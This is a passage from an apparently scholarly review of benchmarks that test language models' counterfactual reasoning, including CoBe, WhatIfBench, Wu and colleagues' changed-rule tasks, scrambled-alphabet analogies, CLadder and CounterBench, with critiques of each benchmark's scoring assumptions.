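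Gerstenberg, Bechlivanidis and Lagnado, in *Back on track*, review conflicting results on problems like this. In a 2005 study by Sloman and Lagnado, about 80% of participants answered as Pearl's method requires. Rips and Edwards found that almost everyone backtracked when asked about a device in which one component "had not operated", but people backtracked less when the component "had failed", which suggests a local fault. Gerstenberg and colleagues repeated the "had not operated" version with 40 people. On a device that needed both middle components to work, 24 participants backtracked and 8 answered as Pearl's method requires. Edwards and Rips, in *Explanations of Counterfactual Inferences*, similarly found that participants avoided breaking causal links that always hold.

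The order of the questions explains some of the conflict. In a second experiment, Gerstenberg and colleagues asked half of 320 people about the cause of the changed event first, and the other half about its final effect first. People asked about the cause first backtracked more, and most of those asked about the effect first did not backtrack. Navarre, Quillien and colleagues later fitted several mathematical models to these answers in *Explaining order effects in counterfactual reasoning*. The most accurate model allows backtracking and tends to treat a person's earlier answers as facts when it predicts the later ones.

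This gives CoBe some support, because a direct question about effects mostly gets the answer that its answer keys require. But a rewriting task is not quite the same as a direct question. The alloy passage begins with the carbon content, so anyone who rewrites it in order has to decide about the cause before reaching the changed event. If the order effect carries over to writing, which nobody in these studies tested, the format encourages backtracking. A story with backtracking also reads more naturally. CoBe's expected answer to a passage about a bad concert is that the audience had an excellent experience despite distorted audio and uncomfortable seats, and few people who ask for a rewrite would want that story.

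Raghavan and colleagues found almost no difference between their three phrasings and concluded that the models did not misread the question. However, none of the three includes an instruction to leave earlier events alone or a suggestion that the premise was a local fluke, so a model that backtracks on one will probably backtrack on all of them. The human ratings don't settle the matter either, because the raters were instructed to reject any answer that changed events not downstream of the premise, and one of their two worked examples rejected a rewrite because "it changes prior events". Their agreement therefore measures how consistently people can apply CoBe's rule, but not whether they would have chosen it.

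Backtracking could account for a large share of the failures. About half of CoBe's scenarios are chains, in which A causes B and B causes C. In a pure chain, the only events that the premise should leave unchanged are the causes of the event it alters, so a model that changes one of them is backtracking. The researchers break their scores down by causal structure, but not by whether the premise changes the first event in a chain or the last. A shared preference for backtracking might also explain why the largest models score only a little higher than Gemma-27B. Raghavan and colleagues take the small gap to mean that extra scale does little for counterfactual reasoning, but extra ability would not help a model that interprets the question as calling for backtracking.

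Other failures are failures on either reading. Llama3-8B had a woman walk east across the Brooklyn Bridge at 6 PM, facing the setting sun. No change to her past would make the sun set in the east, but "setting sun" is a natural phrase to write after "6 PM". The recombination hypothesis predicts this kind of error, though the example comes from a small model released in 2024.

Professor Vance's clear sky is almost as strong a case, and it comes from a much better model. If the music and the weather are unrelated, the clouds should stay even in an answer that backtracks. Gemini's answer makes sense only if something connects the two, such as the professor playing music when the forecast is good. Von Kügelgen and colleagues proved that backtracking counterfactuals cannot distinguish a cause from a common cause when the two arrangements produce the same outcomes for every setting of the background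 variables. But the passage mentions no forecast, so a reader has to invent one to defend the answer.

Researchers could easily separate misreading from inability by telling the models to keep every earlier event unchanged and measuring how much the scores rise. CoBe leaves out such instructions on purpose, because it is meant to test what a model does with an ordinary request. For that purpose, the result matters whether the models misread the request or were unable to fulfil it, because someone who wants a case study about reporting a surgeon's mistake can't use a version in which the surgeon made none.

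### Grading open explanations

In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested much broader questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never become popular. Their benchmark, WhatIfBench, dates from August 2026 and has 220 questions from public sources such as Quora, an alternate-history forum and the *xkcd What If* site. Of these, 113 are about science and technology, 79 about history and society, and 28 about both. The questions have no reference answers, and two answers that reach different conclusions can both score well.

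The scoring system, PRISM, averages two scores. For the process score, GPT-5.4 breaks an answer into short claims and draws links between them, each with a label such as cause, contrast or background. It then checks each causal link separately to see whether the answer explicitly supports it. The score is the percentage of causal links that pass. For the rubric score, GPT-5.4 grades the answer from 1 to 10 on several criteria written for that question, such as whether it keeps to the premise and explains the main mechanisms.

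The last two columns of the table cover only weak answers, those with a final score below 60. A causal gap is a link the answer does not support or a missing step between two events.

| Model | Process score | Rubric score | Final score | Weak answers with a causal gap | Weak answers with premise drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 65.94 | 63.31 | 64.62 | 49.3% | 14.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.39 | 54.82 | 59.11 | 60.6% | 30.3% |
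| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 60.43 | 52.24 | 56.33 | 61.9% | 38.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.78 | 54.50 | 55.12 | 70.3% | 35.5% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.07 | 46.45 | 52.26 | 59.9% | 38.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 54.07 | 49.92 | 51.99 | 66.5% | 38.6% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the causal reasoning behind fluent counterfactual stories is often fragile. The figures for premise drift partly support this, since for most of these models, about a third of weak answers depart from the stated premise. The figures don't show how common drift is overall, because better models give fewer weak answers.

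The process score is weaker evidence because it measures whether an answer states its causal links, not whether those links are real. It would give full credit to the claim that the sky stayed clear because Professor Vance played a symphony, and none to a true link left for the reader to infer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the score does not measure real-world causal correctness.

The measure is also severe, because the judge's prompt requires it to be "adversarially strict" and to say no by default. Human auditors accepted about nine in ten of the links GPT-5.4 extracted from answers, but the judge rejected about a third of the causal links in an average GPT-5.5 answer. The two checks differ, but the results suggest that many causal gaps are steps a human reader would easily have filled in.

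The rubric score depends more on truth, since the judge must mark down major factual errors, but it also rewards details the model wasn't asked for. In the example that Wang and colleagues publish in full, the model was asked what would have happened if the United States had had female combat pilots in the Second World War, and was told only to answer "carefully and directly". It predicted a modest military benefit and larger social effects, and gave reasons for both. The answer scored 3, 5, 6, 6 and 5 on the five criteria, or 50%. It lost marks for not mentioning Soviet women pilots and for saying little about how the services would have organized women's units.

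The answer got the 3 because it didn't supply a "point of divergence", meaning an earlier change in American society or military policy that would have made female combat pilots plausible. This criterion therefore requires backtracking. An answer that rewrites the causes of the premise would fail on CoBe, whereas this answer lost marks for not doing so. Either rule can be appropriate, since Reiss's historians would also want to know how the pilots came to be there. But a model that always followed one of these conventions would lose marks on the other benchmark, even if it understood cause and effect perfectly.

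Wang and colleagues tested their scoring more thoroughly than Raghavan and colleagues did. Asking GPT-5.5 for longer or shorter answers changed its final score by less than one point. Answers that merely restated the question got 2 on the process score and 10, the lowest possible score, on the rubric. When Claude Sonnet 5 replaced GPT-5.4 as judge, the six models ranked in the same order and no final score moved by more than 1.6 points, so GPT-5.5's lead does not come from having a judge from the same company. PRISM's final scores correlated with human ratings at 0.83, compared with 0.94 between human raters.

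These checks rule out the simplest ways to get a high score without reasoning. But none of them had the judge score a fluent answer with clear but false causal claims, which would have most directly tested whether the scoring can distinguish reasoning from storytelling.

Two further results make it harder to say what WhatIfBench measures. The six models rank in nearly the same order on it as on a general index of model ability (a correlation of 0.94), so it may mostly reflect how knowledgeable and thorough a model is. The process score also depends on the prompt. With the standard prompt, GPT-5.5 scored 73 on science questions and 57 on history and society. With a prompt that guides the model through causal reasoning, it scored 64 on science and 68 on history and society. Wang and colleagues conclude from the standard-prompt scores that history and society are harder for models, but the guided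 prompt reversed that order for GPT-5.5's process score.

Multiple-choice answers can be scored without a judge. In *METER*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 4,145 passages and wrote three five-option questions about each, one for each level of Pearl's ladder. Without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-5 scored 93% on identifying causes, 82% on interventions and 72% on counterfactuals, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 94%, 82% and 73%. With worked examples, their counterfactual scores rose to 74% and 77%. The decline from level to level fits Pearl's ladder, though the questions and wrong options also differ between levels.

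These scores can't be compared with those on CoBe, because choosing an answer is easier than writing one. A model can sometimes find the right option by rejecting those that contradict the passage, without following the consequences of the premise. Fixed options also don't remove the disputed judgments, because someone still has to decide which answers are correct. Li and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro draft the counterfactual questions and their correct answers, which human annotators then edited.

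## Changing the rules of familiar tasks

Scores on CoBe and WhatIfBench depend on judgments about what a changed event should not affect, and readers can reasonably disagree with those judgments. Changing a rule of arithmetic avoids this problem, because anyone who understands the question agrees that 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10 and 100 in base 9. Base-9 addition is a counterfactual task variant, meaning a familiar task whose rules change but whose general procedure stays the same.

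These variants are simpler than the questions at the top of Pearl's ladder. The premise is a standing rule rather than a change to something that happened, so the model doesn't have to infer a hidden background from the facts. It only has to accept the premise and compute what follows. A model that can't do this is very unlikely to answer the harder questions correctly.

### One task in two worlds

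Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues set out the method in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). They describe a task as a function that turns an input x into an output y under a "world" w, which is the set of conditions that the task takes for granted. For addition, x is the pair of numbers and w includes the base. The test keeps the task and changes only the world:

f(27, 62) = 89 in base 10
f(27, 62) = 100 in base 9

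In base 9 the digits run from 0 to 8, and each column carries at nine instead of ten. To add 27 and 62, we start with the right-hand column, which adds up to nine (7 + 2), so we write 0 and carry 1. The left-hand column also adds up to nine (2 + 6 + 1), so we write 0 and carry 1 again, which gives 100. Someone who can add in base 10 only has to change when they carry.

A lower score in base 9 than in base 10 would suggest that a model has stored facts and habits that work only in base 10. Wu and colleagues say this inference holds only if the task is about equally hard in both bases.

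A model could also fail because it didn't understand the new rule. Each task therefore includes a comprehension check, a simple question that tests for this. In base 11, where A stands for ten, one check is to give the number that comes after 11A (120).

The table lists the 11 tasks with the accuracy of GPT-4, the strongest of the four models in the study. A range shows accuracy across several versions of the changed rule. Except when writing code, the model was told to think step by step.

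| Task | Usual rule | Changed rule | Usual score (%) | Changed score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base 10 | Base 8, 9, 11 or 16 | 98.2 | 38.6–74.0 |
| Predicting a program's output | Lists count from 0 | Lists count from 1 | 73.5 | 24.8 |
| Writing a program | Lists count from 0 | Lists count from 1 | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| Finding a sentence's subject and verb | English word order | Five other orders | 76.0 | 66.0–70.0 |
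| Logical deduction | Premises fit common sense | Premises violate it | 98.8 | 82.7 |
| Locating objects in a room | Fixed compass directions | Swapped, rotated or shuffled directions | 98.0 | 9.0–71.0 |
| Drawing an object with code | Upright | Upside down or rotated | 86.0 | 47.0–52.0 |
| Fingering chords (guitar) | Standard tuning | One or two strings retuned | 42.5 | 10.0–25.8 |
| Recalling a note from a famous tune | C major | Other keys | 64.3 | 44.9 |
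| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Normal starting position | Knights and bishops swapped | 87.8 | 53.6 |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | Normal rules | Rule for numbers inverted | 100.0 | 61.0 |

All four models date from 2022 or 2023, before reasoning models, so these scores are a historical record and no guide to current models.

### What the drops looked like

Addition gave the largest gaps. The last column of this table shows how often each model passed the comprehension check in base 9.

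| Model | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 | Check, base 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 | 90.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 12.6 | 9.8 | 99.0 | 2.7 | 17.7 | 77.0 |
| Claude 1.3 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 98.7 | 4.0 | 6.6 | 47.5 |
| PaLM-2 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 82.2 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 53.5 |

Half of the check questions asked for the number after one ending in the base's highest digit, which requires a carry, and the other half used numbers ending in 0, which don't. A model that ignored the base and counted as usual would score 50%. Claude and PaLM-2 scored about that, so their failures at base-9 addition may show only that they didn't understand the rule. GPT-4's failures are informative because it passed 90% of the checks and still got most of the sums wrong.

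All four models tended to do better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11. GPT-4 scored 74.0% in base 16 and 38.6% in base 9. Difficulty alone would not predict this gap, because base 16 has 136 different pairs of digits to add and base 9 has 45. Among the altered guitar tunings, GPT-4 did best on drop-D, the only one in the test that guitarists commonly use. In both tasks, accuracy followed how often people write about a rule, as the recombination hypothesis predicts.

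Worked examples in the prompt closed much of the gap. With one example, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 60.2% to 97.3% in base 8, but fell from 56.5% to 25.7% in base 11. With sixteen examples, it reached 88.4% in base 9, 86.9% in base 11 and 88.7% in base 16, compared with 99.9% in base 10. Wu and colleagues stress the gap that remained, but the gain matters too. Examples in a prompt don't alter the network, so GPT-4 could already do much of what base-9 addition requires. However, part of the gain may have come from looking up column sums in the examples. Sixteen two-digit examples contain 32 column sums, which could cover a good share of the 45 pairs of base-9 digits.

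Results on longer numbers are harder to interpret. On four-digit sums, GPT-4 scored 83.4% in base 10 and 14.6% in base 9. Wu and colleagues attribute the slower decline in base 10 to memorization. But there are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, so GPT-4 can hardly have stored most of the sums, and the accuracy of any procedure that makes fewer errors per column will decline more slowly. In base 9, GPT-4's score of 38.6% on two-digit sums corresponds to about 62% accuracy per column, which would give 15% on four columns, almost exactly its actual score. GPT-4 plausibly followed a general procedure for adding columns and relied on stored facts within each column, much as people do with the sums they learned at school.

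#### Errors that recitation does not predict

The chess task shows whether wrong answers followed the old rule, which accuracy alone doesn't. Of the 400 openings Wu and colleagues chose, half were legal in normal chess but illegal after the knights and bishops swapped places, and the other half were the reverse. A model that ignored the swap would therefore get nearly every answer wrong. Judging by GPT-4's 87.8% on normal chess, it would have scored about 12% if it had ignored the swap.

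GPT-4 scored 53.6%, close to chance, although it named the new starting squares correctly every time. Simple premise drift, in which the model goes back to the rules of normal chess, can't explain that score. GPT-4 may have stopped giving the usual answers without being able to work out the new ones, or it may have given the same answer for nearly every opening.

GPT-4's performance on the compass task looks more like drift. In this task, the model reads where three objects stand in a room and gives their coordinates. When the researchers swapped east and west, GPT-4 placed 57% of individual objects correctly. A model that ignored the swap would get about half right, because objects to the north and south don't move. In the same answers, GPT-4 listed the new coordinates of all four directions correctly every time, so it stated the rule and then often failed to use it. But when the researchers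 reversed all four directions, so that ignoring the change would put every object in the wrong place, GPT-4 still placed 36% correctly.

PaLM-2's accuracy on whole rooms rose from 84% to 95% under one changed rule, which swapped north and south. The "usual" rule in this task put north at (0, −1), because image software often measures downwards from the top of the screen. The swap puts north at (0, 1), as on an ordinary school graph. The choice of default rule is a guess about the training text.

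Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist to varying degrees. Most scores under changed rules were better than chance, and models that did well under the usual rule mostly did well under the changed one. If scores under the usual rule came only from recall, there would be no reason for them to be related to scores under the changed rule.

### When a changed rule makes the task harder

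Some of these variants are harder than the tasks they replace, so not all of the drop is evidence of recitation. In SET, each card has a color, a shape, a shading and a number, and for each attribute the three cards of a set must be all the same or all different. Any two cards therefore determine the third. The changed rule requires exactly two of the three numbers to match. If the first two cards show 2 and 1, the third can show either, so the player must work out two possible cards and look for both. Part of GPT-4's fall from 100% to 61% may come from that extra search.

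The melody task can also take an extra step, because a musician who knows a tune in C major may recall the note in that key and then transpose it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the changed task harder, but reply that needing the extra step is a sign of having learned the tune in one key. The reply is fair, but many competent musicians also need that step, so by this standard they would count as reciting too.

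For the addition task, the researchers kept only sums whose answer differed from the base-10 answer. Every sum in bases 8 and 9 therefore involved a carry, whereas about a quarter of random two-digit sums in base 10 involve none. This difference can't explain the gap, because GPT-4 got all 1,000 base-10 sums right, including those with carries, when it wasn't told to think step by step.

Other features make the variants too easy to be a strict test. MATLAB and R number list elements from 1, so the training text also contains the "changed" rule for lists. In the logic task, the researchers made the premises false by replacing words, such as "dogs" with "headphones". A model could put the original word back and solve the familiar problem without reasoning from the false premise. The drop in performance could therefore be smaller than under an entirely new rule.

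One way to find out whether a variant is harder is to give it to people. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this with number puzzles in which the solver fills the empty cell of a three-by-three grid. Moving the empty cell from its usual place at the bottom right did not make the puzzles harder for people, whose accuracy went from 71.5% to 77.1%, but GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 47.7%. GPT-4 had correctly located the empty cell in all nine cases of a comprehension check. Replacing the digits with symbols, which looks like a more drastic change, hardly affected either people or GPT-4.

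People also have trouble with unfamiliar content. They reason more reliably when the subject matter of a problem supports the correct inference, as Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*. Few would conclude from this that people only recite. Wu and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that people would also do worse under changed rules if they had to hurry but could manage with enough time.

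### The scrambled alphabet

The most detailed comparison between models and people concerns letter-string analogies. If abcd becomes abce, what does ijkl become? Most people answer ijkm. In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did better than the average of 57 students on most types of these problems, and they credited the model with an emergent ability to reason by analogy. To test whether GPT-3 was repeating its training data, Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, made the problems less familiar by inventing an alphabet and using steps of two letters instead of one.

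Lewis and Mitchell tested this more systematically. They reordered 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols, and printed the new alphabet above each problem. For example, if b and u trade places, the alphabet begins a, u, c, d, e, and in "aucd becomes auce" the last letter moves forward by one. They gave the problems to 263 people recruited online and to three OpenAI models.

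On the simplest problems, averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75.4% right, GPT-3 48.8%, GPT-4 45.2% and GPT-3.5 35.0%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, but the models got worse as the alphabet became stranger, and did worst with symbols. Yet when Lewis and Mitchell asked which letter comes before or after another in a scrambled alphabet, GPT-4 was right at least 97% of the time.

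The contrast weakened on harder problems, such as those that also reversed the order of the letters or put an irrelevant letter between each pair. With three such complications, people scored 26.0% and GPT-4 scored 19.5%, and neither did much worse when the alphabet changed.

#### What the reply changed

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) offered another explanation for the drop. They argued that solving a problem in a scrambled alphabet requires converting each letter into its position, and that language models are bad at counting. They let a version of GPT-4 write and run code, which it usually used to look up positions. For the string qahv, it found positions 12, 13, 14 and 15 (counting from 0), identified that the last letter had moved forward by two, and applied the same shift to a new string.

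With code, GPT-4 solved 40 of 60 problems with one-letter steps and 30 of 60 with two-letter steps. Its overall accuracy did not differ significantly from that of 196 human participants, who averaged 51.5% on the two-letter problems. Without code, GPT-4 did much worse than people. The result was nearly the same with a second, newly invented alphabet, so GPT-4 probably had not memorized the published problems.

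The two conditions also differed in whether GPT-4 could write out its reasoning. The prompt without code told it to give only the answer. The prompt with code didn't, and GPT-4 typically wrote a long chain of thought. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from counting by computer and how much from writing out the reasoning. It does show that GPT-4 could find the rule in an alphabet it had probably never seen, which a model that only recited could not do.

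Lewis and Mitchell reject the claim that the problems require counting. Continuing a sequence requires knowing which letter follows which, but not each letter's numerical position in the alphabet. Their comprehension checks support this view, since GPT-4 found the next letter almost perfectly without code. But a model that can do this when asked directly may still fail when it has to spot the rule, find the letter and write the new string, all without intermediate steps. The disagreement is largely about whether such a failure is evidence against analogical reasoning or only a result of the test conditions.

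Some of the errors in both studies were reasonable answers to a different reading of the problem. Suppose bfghi becomes efghi, and the solver has to change hirkl in the same way. The intended rule is to repair the alphabetical sequence, which gives hijkl. A solver could also replace the first letter with e, which gives eirkl. Webb and colleagues found that 23 of GPT-4's 50 errors (46%) followed a valid alternative rule, compared with 39% of the human errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

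### Results on newer models

By November 2026, the best of the five models tested in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) had almost no trouble with the scrambled alphabet. Each model received 1,200 problems from the benchmark that Webb and colleagues had used.

| Model | One-letter steps (%) | Two-letter steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2 | 97.3 |
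| Kimi-K3 | 90.5 | 85.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3 | 62.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7 | 29.5 |

Four of the five models beat the earlier human average of 51.5% on two-letter steps. GPT-5.4's performance depended on its reasoning effort, and at the low setting it scored 89.3% on one-letter steps. This fits the idea that earlier models had learned the rule but lacked room to apply it.

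The results don't establish that GPT-5.4 would do as well with other alphabets. Long and colleagues used a single scrambled alphabet from a benchmark that had been public for about two years, so the newer models could have trained on it. Repeating the test with a fresh alphabet, as Webb and colleagues did, would be an easy check. Long and colleagues also don't say whether the models could run code.

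The low scores also need careful interpretation, because Long and colleagues accepted only the intended answer. Repairing a sequence was the hardest task for several models, and Qwen3.8-27B got only 3% of those problems right on two-letter steps. In the earlier study, GPT-4 missed all ten problems of this type, but every one of its answers followed a valid alternative rule. Some of the newer models' wrong answers may also follow valid alternative rules.

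#### Mathematics with false rules

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for correct final answers, so it might teach either general reasoning or habits that suit the usual rules. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used it to train two small Qwen2.5 models on MATH, a collection of competition problems. They then had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite some test problems around an invented rule. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.8% on the ordinary test and 41.2% on the altered one, while the 3-billion-parameter model scored 64.2% and 36.0%.

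One altered problem changes the order of operations so that addition and subtraction come before multiplication and division. The model must evaluate (3x − 2)/(x − 2) at x = 0. Under the new order, the numerator is 3 × (0 − 2) = −6 and the denominator is −2, so the answer is 3. The trained model followed the standard order and answered 1. Chen and colleagues take this as definitive evidence that the model recites instead of reasoning.

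That conclusion is too strong. The model got 41.2% of the altered problems right, so it cannot have followed the usual rules throughout. Even in the example, a careful reader might treat "3x" as a single quantity and arrive at 1. Chen and colleagues also give no score for the original models on the altered problems, so it is unclear whether reinforcement learning worsened the weakness, reduced it or had no effect.

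Some of the altered rules don't describe a coherent world either. One problem asks for the number of divisors of 12 under a formula that gives 5. But 12 has six divisors (1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12) whatever the formula, so the model must either redefine "number of divisors" or assert something false. It doesn't face this choice when working in base 9. Three doctoral students reviewed 50 of the altered problems and judged about 93% unambiguous and 95% solvable, but their criteria did not cover whether Gemini's reference answers were correct.

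#### Programs with redefined symbols

The rules of a programming language can be changed while remaining coherent and exact. Aditya Thimmaiah and colleagues gave models a complete set of rules for a small programming language and asked them to predict a program's final state, the rules that applied and the full sequence of steps. In one version, familiar symbols exchanged meanings, so that "+" meant subtraction. In another, the operations had new symbols from the Caucasian Albanian script, which appears in few texts.

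*Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) uses the same two kinds of change and lists the exchanges, which include "<" with ">" and "+" with "−". For example, suppose a program starts with i = 5 and replaces i with i + 1 while i < 3. Under the usual rules the loop never runs, and i stays at 5. Under the exchanged rules the program subtracts 1 while i is greater than 3, so i ends at 3. A model that reverts to the usual meanings will answer 5, and a model that mixes the two sets of rules may give another result.

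Comparing the two versions also separates two reasons for failure. Exchanged symbols conflict with what the model learned in training, while new symbols are only unfamiliar. Both versions use the same programs and require the same steps, so if a model does well with new symbols and badly with exchanged ones, its training is interfering.

Of the 11 models tested, only Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) did well on all three tasks, according to CosmicAI's *Exploring the question "Can large language models (LLMs) condition their reasoning on…"* (2026), a summary by the researchers' institute. It still failed when the programs had nested loops and complicated branches. Thimmaiah and colleagues conclude that the ability to follow supplied rules is rare and that the problem is largely unsolved. The failure on complicated programs is weaker evidence of interference than the other results, because such programs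 are hard to trace under any rules.

Together with the alphabet results, this suggests that the leading reasoning models can follow a changed rule when the problem is short, but that this ability varies widely between models released at about the same time. Renaming a program's variables without changing any rule tests for a different weakness, as does renaming the actions in a planning problem.

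### Answers that nobody had written

If no human has solved a problem, its solution can't have been in a model's training text. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, The Decoder reported that month. By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample is very quick to check and highly unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search.

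The models could not have produced these mathematical results by recitation alone. They may have used familiar techniques, as mathematicians do, but they had to combine them into an argument or object that met conditions nobody had met before. Mathematicians also routinely suppose something false and derive a contradiction, so a system that can produce new proofs can probably work from some premises it would otherwise reject.

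Unlike an everyday what-if question, a mathematical problem states its premises, and a reader or a program can check each step. In the story about Professor Vance, the model had to know without being told that music doesn't affect clouds, and nobody checked the ending as the model wrote it. Skill at proving theorems might not have prevented Gemini 3.1 Pro's mistake.

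## Counterfactual questions with computed answers

Researchers can make answers to what-if questions easy to check by inventing the causal system themselves. They choose some variables and the rules that connect them, compute what a change would do, and then put the question into words. The right answer doesn't depend on anyone's judgment, and a program can generate as many new questions as the researchers need.

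The best-known collection of such questions is CLadder, which Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023. According to *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi and Forkert, 2025), it contains 10,112 yes-or-no questions, of which 3,792 are counterfactual and the rest belong to the two lower levels of Pearl's ladder. Some questions name implausible causes, such as a full moon that affects vaccination rates, and others use invented words, so a model can't answer them from general knowledge.

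Chen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *CounterBench*, reprint one of the counterfactual items. In its invented world, a room is dark if someone blows out the candle and the candle has wax. The candle does have wax. Would the room be dark if nobody had blown the candle out? The rule is

Dark = BlownOut AND Wax

1. Abduction: the question states that the candle has wax, so Wax = 1.
2. Intervention: set BlownOut to 0.
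3. Prediction: Dark = 0 AND 1 = 0, so the answer is "no".

Another version replaces blowing out the candle with having a brother. This makes no physical sense, but the calculation and the answer stay the same.

In 2023, GPT-4 scored 62% on CLadder's counterfactual questions and 70% overall, where guessing would score 50%. Vamosi and Forkert later tested Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model, which scored 72% on the counterfactual questions and 84% overall. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* that current reasoning models regularly score above 90% on newly generated CLadder questions.

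### Right answers without the causal calculation

Those recent scores are weaker evidence than they look. Many CLadder questions about the average effect of a treatment give the outcome rates without and with the treatment, then ask whether the treatment raises the rate. Comparing the two rates gives a first-level answer to a second-level question. It would fail for the invented drug in Bareinboim and colleagues' example, where treated patients survived more often although the drug did more harm than good. But Clarke and colleagues found that the comparison gives the right answer to nearly all CLadder questions of this type. It works almost as well on third-level questions about how a treatment affected the people who received it.

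To test how well such patterns predict the answers, they trained a random forest, a simple statistical method that combines many decision trees, on surface features of the questions. It got 87% right. They also fine-tuned four open language models that had probably not seen CLadder before. The models' accuracy started between 52% and 64%, and all four passed 80% after 2,000 examples and 94% after 16,000.

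Clarke and colleagues then deleted the background conditions and the description of the causal diagram, which a formal solution needs. Five leading models' accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. The researchers conclude that the models most likely learned CLadder's patterns from copies of the data in their training text.

The deletions show that a model can score well on CLadder without using the causal diagram, but not where the models got the shortcut. Most people who saw one rate for treated patients and another for untreated patients would compare the two, so a model could do the same without having seen CLadder. Wherever the shortcut came from, a score above 90% is weak evidence that a model can calculate a counterfactual.

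### Supplying the procedure

Each of CounterBench's 1,200 questions describes between five and nine events with invented names, lists which events cause which, and asks whether the last event would occur if an earlier event had not. The questions don't require comparing probabilities. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy on each type of question under three kinds of prompt. CausalCoT is a general procedure for causal questions that Jin and colleagues published with CLadder, and CoIn is Chen and colleagues' own procedure.

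| Type | What changes | Ordinary prompt | CausalCoT | CoIn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | One event does not happen | 50.4 | 80.4 | 100.0 |
| Joint | Two events do not happen | 50.4 | 80.8 | 90.0 |
| Nested | One event does not happen, and within that scenario another does not | 54.8 | 81.6 | 88.4 |
| Conditional | One event does not happen, and the question reports another as observed | 54.4 | 72.4 | 89.6 |
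| Backdoor | One event does not happen, and a common cause affects both it and the outcome | 54.0 | 60.5 | 76.5 |
| All questions | | 52.8 | 75.8 | 89.4 |

DeepSeek-V3 improved in the same way, from 51.9% to 74.2% with CausalCoT and 91.8% with CoIn. Both models date from 2024.

CoIn instructs the model to extract the rules and the known facts, infer what it can about the actual situation, make the counterfactual change, work forward one event at a time, and check the result against the rules. This helped in one published example, where Nuv causes Druk, the absence of Druk causes Plog, and a chain of further events leads from Plog to Wrox. The model was asked whether Wrox would occur without Nuv. It would, because without Nuv there is no Druk, so Plog occurs and leads to Wrox. Under CausalCoT, the model drew an arrow from Druk to Plog and concluded that without Druk there would be no Plog.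 The arrow showed that Druk affects Plog, but not that Druk prevents it. Under CoIn, the model wrote "NOT" into the rule and got the right answer.

As with GPT-4's base-9 sums, a gain this large from a prompt means that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 could already do each step but could not choose and organize the steps without help. This matters for ordinary what-if questions, where the user rarely supplies a procedure. The procedure was also not enough on its own, since GPT-3.5 rose only from 50.6% to 58.9% and an older GPT-3 model stayed at chance.

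Some of the gain may have come from the test conditions. In the published example, the model answered the ordinary prompt with the single word "No", so it had no intermediate text to work with. The ordinary prompt also doesn't define "causes". In everyday English, "A causes B" doesn't imply that B never happens without A, but the questions must be read that way to match the answer key. Two doctoral students scored 97.75% on a sample of the questions, after practice examples, detailed guidelines and a discussion of how to answer.

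This ambiguity may also explain why Clarke and colleagues found that newer models with high CLadder scores did no better than chance on CounterBench. They take this as evidence that the CLadder scores don't reflect a general skill. A mismatch over the format or the meaning of the rules is at least as plausible, because GPT-4o answered 89% of the same questions correctly once it had instructions, and models that can now prove new theorems should be able to follow nine yes-or-no rules.

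One of CoIn's worked examples describes a situation that its own rules make impossible. The event hwax occurs only if pexu is present and kraz is absent, but pexu always causes kraz, and the example still reports hwax as observed. The models did well anyway, so they probably benefited more from the general layout of the solution than from the details of this example.

### Inferring hidden background values

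In the candle question, abduction took no effort because the question stated that the candle had wax. Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Executable Counterfactuals* that many tests of counterfactual reasoning, including CounterBench, effectively skip this step. The model only has to put in the new values and calculate forward, which is a second-level task.

Their own questions use short computer programs that contain a hidden number. One program takes an input x and draws a whole number r between 2 and 8. It follows three rules:

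- If x is above 15 and r is below 5, it returns x + r.
- If x is above 15 and r is 5 or more, it returns r × x.
- If x is 15 or less, it returns r − x.

Suppose the program returned 23 when x was 20. What would it have returned if x had been 1 and r had been the same? Since 23 is not a multiple of 20, the program must have added r to x, so r = 3. With x = 1, it would have returned 3 − 1 = 2. In the matching second-level question, the researchers reveal r, so the model only has to run the program with the new input.

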